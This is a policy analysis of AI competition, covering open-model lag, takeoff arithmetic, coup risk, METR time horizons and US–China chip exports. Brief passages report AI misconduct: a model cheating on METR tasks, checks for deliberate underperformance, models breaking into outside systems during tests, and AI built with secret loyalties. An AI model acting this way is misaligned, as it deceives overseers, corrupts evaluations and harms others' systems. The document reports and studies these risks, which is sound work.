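Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

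How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on what researchers measure. In cybersecurity, where having the best model matters a great deal, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely explanation is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Open-weight models still limit the leading companies' power, since customers who dislike their terms can switch to a model less than a year behind.

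### What a three-month lead is worth

All this evidence comes from a period when AI improved at a fairly steady rate. Whether a small lead stays small depends on that rate.

If the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, roughly its pace since late 2024, a company three months behind the leader trails by 3.5 points. That is about the gap between Google and the leaders in October 2026, and many customers would not notice it.

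Suppose A's AI becomes good enough at research to make A's progress ten times as fast, and B's AI reaches the same level three months later. During those three months, A gains 35 points and B gains 3.5, which only brings B to where A started. B then speeds up too, but stays 35 points behind. If A had the top score of 173, B would have 138, slightly below OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025. B would be like a company competing with Claude Fable 5.2 using a model almost two years old.

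| B's lag | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 140 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 0.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 12 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 35 points |

B is still three months behind A, but those three months now contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate. To be as close to A in capability as before, B would have to be only nine days behind. *AI 2027* relies on the same arithmetic when it makes a two-month lead decisive.

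The example leaves out several things that would help B. B could hire A's staff, learn from A's published models or steal A's unpublished ones. A's research might run short of chips, in which case cleverer AI would speed it up much less than tenfold. If progress were only 1.35 times as fast, as Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 might imply, the gap would be 4.7 points. To turn its lead on the index into power, A would still have to use its three months to do something lasting, such as buying up the supply of chips or breaking into B's computers.

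Being closely matched before a takeoff does limit the leader's advantage, because a company with a one-month lead would get 12 points ahead instead of 35. But the way AI companies repeatedly overtook each other in 2025 shows only that none could dominate at that year's pace of progress.

### Models the public cannot use

The comparisons also cover only released or announced models. Raschka noted that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

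AI companies use some of their models before anyone else can. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said that a then-unreleased internal version of Astra was behind advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that, before release, the models had helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before the public. Thirteen days make little difference today, but at ten times the pace of progress they would be worth five points.

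A company whose AI was speeding up its research might gain more from keeping its best model private than from selling it. It could keep releasing products about as good as its rivals', so public rankings would still look close. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing what models companies use internally, which is a reason to require companies to report them.

Even a released model may not be equally available to everyone. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved. This is a sensible way to prevent misuse, but it also means a private company decides which hospitals, banks and researchers get the more useful version. According to Axios, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both worried in 2026 about a small group of gatekeepers,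 and Anthropic's control over access to Mythos is a mild example of such gatekeeping.

### Five companies as a concentrated industry

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Five companies with 20% each score 2,000. American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Sacks's "Goldilocks" industry would count as highly concentrated even if all five companies were the same size, and unequal shares would raise the score. Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models, and a market of four companies would score at least 2,500.

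The companies also depend on one another and on the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, although Google also competes with it. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Even with open weights, anyone who wants to train a better model, or run a very large one for millions of people, still needs a data centre. The railroad-style rules that Ali proposed, which would stop suppliers from favouring some customers over others, address this dependence more directly than rules about models do.

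Competition gives customers some power, and fear of losing them probably helped persuade OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. But competition restrains companies less when they want the same thing. For example, OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz backed the same campaign against state AI laws.

### Seizing power without a monopoly

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup, but AI doing their jobs might not refuse.

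"AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 paper, described three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into a system that the army later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than any person at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

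Convergence protects well against the last of these, exclusive access, because nobody has sole access to an ability that five companies sell. It does little about secret loyalties, since a company could exploit them with one large military contract and would not need a monopoly. It does even less about a head of state, who could buy obedient AI from all five. Davidson and colleagues recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that AI systems refuse to help with a coup. Competition makes several suppliers available, but a government that wants obedient AI will not use them as a safeguard unless a law requires it.

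The threat depends on AI that does not exist yet. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. If AI can't yet replace a research institute's staff, it can't replace an army's officers either. However, governments plan military purchases years ahead, and limits would be easier to agree on before any leader had such systems and wanted to keep them.

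Competition may also restrain the state less than Sacks hoped. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a directive from the US government, ProPakistani reported. Fable 5 had just taken first place on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only one point behind, so users had a good alternative, as Sacks would have predicted. Yet strong competition did not stop the government from restricting the leading model, and the government could have sent OpenAI the same directive. Whether or not the directive was justified, a law defining when officials may do this, with review by a court, would protect companies and their users better than competition does.

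### How a close race affects safety

Close competition can also make each company less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. If the teams know one another's abilities and each wants only to win, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, because any more would let the second team overtake it. Halving the lead therefore halves the leader's care, and the risk of disaster is highest when the teams are closely matched.

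The real industry is less extreme, because it has no single finish line and an unsafe product can lose a company customers and expose it to lawsuits. Competition may improve safety where buyers can judge it. A business choosing an AI agent will prefer one that doesn't delete its files. But it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a criminal attack someone else's hospital. No AI company wants to bear the cost of that safeguard alone, whereas a rule that applied to all of them would leave their competitive positions roughly unchanged.

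In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models into outside systems during security tests. The petition suggests that the signatories did not expect their employers to slow down individually, though it doesn't measure how much safety work competition has prevented. The companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but that might break antitrust law, and in 2026 they disagreed about whether the government should grant a waiver.

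Close competition may also be reducing transparency. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models were now among the least transparent. Companies only weeks apart have good reason to hide their methods, but this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check their safety claims.

### Whether rules would entrench the leaders

The most serious objection to regulating this industry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic case that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. By then, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

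An AI regulator that approved models could end up doing the same. It would depend on the leading companies for expertise, and officials would get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one. Newcomers would wait longest because they would have no record of safe releases. Over time the industry might have fewer companies, each anxious to please the regulator. This closely resembles the alliance Sacks feared, and it is a good argument against licensing.

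Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 25% of revenue for a startup that takes in $20 million, 1% for a company with $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. California's SB 53 would exempt the startup from its main duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a company just over that threshold would still spend about 100 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the $50 billion company.

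The risk of capture varies a good deal among the proposals AI companies made in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding. Existing companies would then be paying for the body that judged their new competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing, along with tighter controls on chips and on distillation, a technique for training one model on another's output. There are security reasons for these controls, but they would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals.

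A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident is much harder to use against newcomers, because companies don't need an official's permission to release a model. Disclosure can also help competitors and customers, who learn what the leading companies would otherwise have kept private. Testing by an outside body falls in between. It would be less open to capture if it were publicly funded, the tests had a fixed deadline, and the body could not block a model without justifying the decision to a court.

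## How much can one model release tell a policymaker?

Testing a new model can reveal a lot about it. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI gave the testing nonprofit METR more access than usual. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist meant to show whether the test results could be trusted. METR concluded that small further improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a danger of AI automating AI research or spreading copies of itself outside anyone's control. A policymaker could reasonably rely on that conclusion. However, people making the slowdown argument used GPT-5 as evidence of how fast AI in general was improving, and one release is much weaker evidence of that.

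### Why GPT-5 was a poor test

OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5's pretraining as it had for earlier generations. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, complained that many judgments of GPT-5 rested on "the false belief that it is based on a much larger base model", Transformer reported.

OpenAI later published data showing how little its pretraining had improved. In November 2026 its chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models came out almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages, especially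 reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

But OpenAI's failure to train a much larger GPT-5 was mild evidence that scaling had become harder. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* cited a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the project was late because it was straining the company's computing capacity. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that OpenAI had been trying without much success to build a model worthy of the name.

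The name also affected how big the advance seemed. Transformer described GPT-5 as the kind of refinement that OpenAI would once have called something like 4.5, and suggested that the company could have used the name GPT-5 for o3. The public would then have seen a leap in April 2025 and a minor update in August, even with the same models and release dates.

Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the advance over GPT-4 "happened in stages". OpenAI had released only one major model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 therefore covered less than four months of progress, while comparing it with GPT-4 covered more than two years. Either comparison is fair only if it accounts for the time between the releases.

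### METR's measurement

METR's main measure of an AI model is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. To estimate a model's time horizon, it runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

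GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, a record at the time. This means it was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. GPT-5's success also varied between tasks of similar length. Of those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a success rate of 80%, its time horizon was only 25 minutes.

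METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". The long-term trend was for the time horizon to double about every seven months. METR had measured o3, released in April, at 1 hour 32 minutes, so at that rate the best model in early August should have reached about 2 hours 13 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. But METR had also suggested that the time horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Doubling every four months would have brought it to about 2 hours 55 minutes, so GPT-5 fitted the long-term trend well but fell short of the faster one.

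Neither comparison is conclusive, because METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 1 to 4.5 hours, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. That range includes both predictions and o3's result, so the measurement alone could not rule out that AI had made no progress since April. It was useful mainly as one more point in a series of models going back to 2019.

### Evidence for a slowdown

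GPT-5 improved only slightly on o3 in many tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported a record 88% on a code-editing test, with a third fewer errors than o3, which implies that o3 had scored about 82%. A gain of six percentage points is useful to programmers, but most people had expected more from OpenAI's next flagship.

A better reason for doubt came from METR's own research on whether its tests measured useful work. When METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Its problems included poor formatting, too few tests and low overall quality. In a separate experiment, METR randomly decided when experienced programmers could use AI tools on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed AI was making them faster.

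Both studies used AI from early 2025, before GPT-5, so they could not show that progress had slowed that summer. They did suggest that the time horizon overstated how much useful work AI could do. If the useful time horizon were always a tenth of the measured one, GPT-5's would be about 14 minutes, but the useful time horizon would still double every seven months.

The trend itself would be misleading if the gap between test results and useful work were growing. That could happen because reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth, which allowed models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. This may be because recent training had not focused on those conditions.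 The possibility of a growing gap was a stronger argument for sceptics than GPT-5's bad launch.

### A worked example

A policymaker can use Bayes' rule to combine a disappointing release with an on-trend measurement. For illustration, suppose the policymaker initially puts a 70% chance on the trend in AI progress continuing and a 30% chance on a slowdown. Suppose also that the chance of a disappointing flagship model is 40% if the trend continues and 80% if there is a slowdown, and that the chance of an on-trend measurement is 60% if the trend continues and 20% if there is a slowdown.

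The table follows 1,000 imaginary cases and keeps only those that match the evidence so far.

| Evidence so far | Trend continues | Slowdown | Probability that the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| A modest flagship | 280 | 240 | 54% |
| A modest flagship and an on-trend measurement | 168 | 48 | 78% |

The modest flagship is evidence of a slowdown, so someone who saw only the launch should become less confident in the trend. The measurement more than offsets this, because it is three times as likely if the trend continues as it is under a slowdown, while the flagship was only twice as likely under a slowdown.

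The 20% estimate for the chance of an on-trend measurement during a slowdown may be too low, because METR's confidence interval was so wide that a model no better than o3 might have looked on trend by luck. At 40%, the final probability would be 64%, slightly below where the policymaker started. The calculation also treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, although both came from the same model.

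### When new evidence should change a policy

Whether a shift like this matters depends on the policy. A precaution is worth taking if p > C/L, where p is the probability that the trend continues, C is the precaution's cost, and L is the average loss it would avoid if the trend continues, allowing for the chance that the precaution fails or that nothing goes wrong anyway.

Suppose a rule on reporting incidents costs $50 million a year and would prevent an average of $500 million a year in losses if the trend continued. The rule is worth having as long as the probability that the trend continues is above 10%, so the decision is the same at 70%, 54% or 78%. To go from 70% to below 10%, the policymaker would need evidence more than 21 times as likely under a slowdown as under a continuing trend. Even four releases as disappointing as the one in the example would not be enough.

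Suppose that a halt to some kinds of AI development costs $60 billion and would avoid an average loss of $100 billion. The threshold is 60%, so the policymaker would drop the halt after the modest flagship release and restore it after the on-trend measurement. A product launch is not strong enough evidence to adopt or drop a policy this close to the threshold.

The precaution could be useful even if the trend stops, because criminals could still misuse existing models. The rule leaves this out, so it sets the threshold for acting too high. But it also leaves out the option of waiting, which can be better than deciding now if good evidence will arrive soon and a law would be hard to repeal.

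Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2025 about forecasts of when AGI will arrive. He thought moderate differences between forecasts, such as a median of six years versus 15, matter little for deciding what to do. He made an exception for very short timelines. If the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%, he thought people should perhaps change their strategy substantially. He also thought the speed of takeoff was much more important to debate than the date of AGI.

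GPT-5 could have mattered under Greenblatt's exception, but probably not enough to reverse anyone's view. Someone who saw a 50% chance of automation within three years would lower that to 20% only on evidence four times as likely if automation wasn't coming in that time as if it was. A modest flagship release that was twice as likely if automation wasn't coming would lower their estimate only to 33%.

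Greenblatt's argument is weaker for projects that take decades. One critic said that several funders had refused to support slow biological research because they expected AGI to arrive first. For such funders, it matters a great deal whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 40% or 90%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) likewise argues that short and long timelines call for different strategies. *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay that favours pausing AI development, argues that a plan is "probably too finicky" if every small change in a forecast affects it. Incident reporting avoids this problem because it is cheap and governments can use the reports whether AGI is six or 15 years away.

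### Alarming releases

Policymakers should be just as careful about releases that seem to show sudden progress. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Mowshowitz thought R1 was a good but ordinary model, well behind the best American ones. He called the reaction to GPT-5 a "reverse DeepSeek moment" because unusual circumstances had again misled people, this time into thinking American AI had stalled.

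R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could build a capable reasoning model, but weaker evidence about what that company would do next. By August, according to Transformer, DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor after having trouble training it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The few million dollars often quoted as the cost of DeepSeek's model was also misleading, because it covered only the final training run and not the research before it. Sacks treated R1 as the moment when belief in imminent superintelligence began to collapse, but a competitor's success is weak evidence of whether AI will soon improve itself.

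Claude Mythos caused similar alarm in 2026, when it appeared to be ahead of the trend in autonomous coding tasks. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, which would bring some progress forward without speeding up later progress. Only a third explanation, that AI was learning general skills that would make each further gain easier, implied a lasting acceleration. METR could not settle the matter with its usual test because it considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

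Scoring rules can also make the same model look frightening or ordinary. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, according to eWeek (2026). If the time horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress, so a legislator who heard only the higher number could be badly misled.

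One alarming model release can justify an urgent response to a specific danger, but a disappointing release cannot show that the danger is far off. If a model can break into hospital computers, hospitals need to repair their systems, whether or not AI progress is speeding up. If it cannot, policymakers learn only that this particular model is not yet a threat to hospitals.

### What later measurements showed

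The trend in METR's time horizons continued after GPT-5 and probably steepened. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, which METR considered on trend. A month later, METR listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Someone watching only OpenAI would have missed most of that gain. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. Among models from 2025, the time horizon had doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* cautioned that the acceleration might be a one-time effect of companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning.

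By November 2026 METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks and still found exponential improvement in some abilities. AI was weaker at work that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The same month, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*,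 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested another explanation, that Anthropic was getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got in 2024.

OpenAI's gains from pretraining, the stage that sceptics thought had stopped producing them, accelerated in early 2026. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next word or word fragment, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct word or fragment had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by about 17%.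 Someone who concluded from GPT-5 that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI was right about the previous two years, but the stall ended about six months later.

This does not mean that AI was becoming more capable seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The LessWrong writer gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had probably fixed its problems with pretraining and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the rapid fall may not last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that broader measures of capability did not show the same break in trend. METR tentatively suggested that this was because models differ in how well they use longer outputs,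 such as written reasoning, and pretraining loss does not measure that ability.

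## Can AI progress be slow and the race with China urgent?

White House advisers also cited competition with China as an argument against regulation. Shortly after GPT-5 came out, Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". On 16 September 2025 he told a Politico conference, "We are in a race with China," and gave this as one reason not to let California set the rules for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. Sacks likewise thought that no takeoff was under way but that the United States could lose its lead because of regulation.

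These views seem to conflict, because a lead of a few months matters most if something decisive will happen in those months, and both men doubted that it would. Whether they contradicted themselves depends on what they thought the two countries were racing toward.

### Krishnan's definition

The day after the Politico conference, Krishnan told Axios that the race covered the whole "stack" of AI technology, meaning chips, models and applications. He said the United States would win if most of the world used American technology, so "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring this by counting the tokens that each country's technology processes, though Axios pointed out that this would be hard for Chinese systems.

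The two views are compatible under this definition. Countries compete hard to sell aircraft, even though nobody expects one new aircraft to make the others obsolete. Early sales of AI chips can also have lasting effects, because programmers who have written software for one company's chips find it hard to switch. Slow progress could even make the competition for customers more urgent, since a cheap Chinese model would remain good enough for longer.

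Mowshowitz complained in August 2025 that people who wanted to treat AI as an ordinary business had "repurposed and conflated" the word "race". He wrote that competition for revenue had nothing to do with the more important race to AGI. Krishnan stated his definition openly, so he was not hiding the change of meaning. But he also spoke of "an insurmountable lead", which suggests a race that someone can win permanently, whereas market share can always change. Axios (2025) noted in July that the race had no clear prize or finish line.

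### Three races

Officials and executives used the word "race" for at least three competitions. The table shows how slow progress and two kinds of frontier regulation would affect each.

| Race | If AI progress is slow | Effect of safety plans and incident reports | Effect of government approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| To build AGI first | Much less urgent | Very small | Serious if it also slows research |
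| For market share | As urgent, perhaps more so | Small, and may increase customers' trust | Delays sales of the newest models |
| For military advantage | New models matter less, but using existing ones well matters as much | Very small | Small if the military can use models while they await approval |

Speed matters most in the race to AGI, because a lead of a few months is likely to last only if AI can rapidly improve itself. Someone who rejects the idea that AGI is imminent therefore gives up the best reason to treat every month as crucial.

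Market share depends on price, quality and trust as well as on having the newest model. A law like SB 53 does not stop Nvidia from selling chips or a startup from building applications. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells AI governance software, argued that America's effort would falter if businesses and consumers didn't trust its approach to safety, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). She had a commercial interest in that view, but the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had made a similar point, blaming the slow adoption of AI partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The plan also blamed complex regulation, which supports Sacks's complaint about fifty different reporting systems.

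Even if AI stops improving, an army can gain a large advantage by using existing models well. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for training military staff, automating routine work and securing access to computing power in an emergency. California's rules for AI developers have little effect on these measures. The administration also wrote that AI's unpredictability made it hard to use where lives were at stake, and wanted more research on controlling it, so safer AI could be an advantage in the race with China.

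### Which race the Action Plan described

The administration published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5 was released. The plan says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to friendly countries. Its recommendations do not mention AGI or superintelligence, so they fit a race for market share, alongside a military one.

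In *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the think tank CNAS, researcher Janet Egan described the plan as a clear change from the Biden administration, which had relied heavily on restricting chip exports, while the Trump administration promoted American technology abroad. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri said that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and that public calls for American "dominance" could make them more reluctant to buy.

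The administration also wanted to deny advanced computing power to "foreign adversaries", and suggested using features in the chips to check their location. It could sell to allies while refusing to sell to adversaries, but its goal of market share was a reason to sell to China.

### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration stopped its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", meaning an outdated one, and said the United States should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He wanted to take sales from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese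 developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025).

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, arguing that officials should compare the H20 with what China could make in large numbers, not with America's best chips. A Commerce Department official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips, 70 times as many, though the chips differed in power. With so few chips of its own, China could gain a lot from outdated American ones. Moolenaar wrote that H20s had already helped DeepSeek develop R1.

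His letter also argued that the policy could fail by its own standard, because if Chinese companies used American chips to build good models and gave them away, the world might adopt Chinese models. If a Chinese company runs its own model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, America's share of the chip market rises but its share of the model market falls. To judge by Krishnan's metric whether this is a gain, one must first decide how much each part of the stack matters. Mowshowitz thought the important question was who owned and used the computing power, not who had manufactured the chips.

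Amodei took the same side as Moolenaar. At the Axios summit where Krishnan gave his definition, Amodei said that chips might be America's only remaining advantage and that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". He argued that even older chips could help improve Chinese models. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon would naturally take this position, because computing power that China buys now could help it build such AI first. The position also suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies.

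Krishnan replied that exports reduced Huawei's revenue and so slowed its development. He also stressed that the United States was selling only older chips in limited numbers. His reply has some merit, because if China will eventually make enough good chips for itself, refusing to sell helps only until then and gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. China's chip supply over the next three years matters most if that period is decisive, but Huawei's growth may matter more if the decisive period is the next twenty.

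The administration sold China older chips but kept back the newest ones, a policy that did not fully match any one race. It would have sold China no useful chips if it had cared only about reaching AGI first, and would have offered the best ones if it had cared only about market share. The compromise suggests that it put market share first but still worried about China's military or about more powerful AI. It also planned to take 15% of the revenue from these sales, which, as Axios noted, would leave American chip makers with less money to compete.

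GPT-5 could not have caused this policy, because Sacks defended the H20 decision on 15 July, more than three weeks before the model launched. Mowshowitz made the same point about the administration's priorities in general, writing that officials were "already determined to go down this path".

### What happened to the chip sales

After the H20 reversal, the research firm Rhodium Group warned that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for independence. By mid-September 2025, Beijing had told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

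In January 2026 the United States began to consider individual applications to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. Beijing restricted imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was three times the number of advanced chips the American official had expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

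Beijing's resistance somewhat supports Krishnan's view that American chips would hold Huawei back, since a government that wanted only better AI models would have let the chips in. But it also shows that the United States could not win much of the Chinese market just by being willing to sell.

The administration kept pursuing both sales and restrictions. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) promoted the American AI Export Program and told other countries that complete technological self-sufficiency was unrealistic. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced American chips because Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. BIS (2026) promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security.

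The Trump administration sometimes put trade ahead of restricting China's access to AI chips. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the supplier Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Investigators suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Such a delay could be sensible in a long commercial rivalry, but it would be hard to justify if a few months could decide the future of AI.

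### A lead of six to nine months

Sacks continued to warn about losing the race at Davos in January 2026, where he said that Western countries risked a "fit of pessimism" and that the United States could lose if states had "1,200 different AI laws", according to *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026). That figure is close to the number of AI bills, not laws, in state legislatures, and few of the bills were about AI safety.

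Moriarty's (2026) *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported that on 8 June 2026 Sacks put America's lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could destroy it. A year earlier he had said that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, according to CIO Dive. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reported the White House's explanation that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. By his estimates, the lead had grown in a year when California and New York enacted frontier AI laws. The estimates were rough and the laws were new, so this does not show that regulation is harmless, but it does not support the claim that such laws were making America lose its lead.

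How much a rule could reduce the lead depends on what it delays. Suppose America is six months ahead and the government makes every developer wait 30 days before releasing a model. The lead in released models would fall to five months and stay there, because every model would come out a month late. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would keep reducing the lead. If China kept its pace, America would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year and all of it in five years.

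Even the 30-day wait might shorten the American lead over China by less than a month. The developer could use the model in its own research during that time, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have to wait too. Sacks's warning is therefore a much stronger argument against rules that delay research than against a law like SB 53, which need not delay a release.

China's experience also counts against the warning. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) pointed out that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations during the four years in which it largely caught up. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public models and test them before release, partly to ensure they comply with censorship. A model must answer at least 90% of sensitive questions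 "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI.

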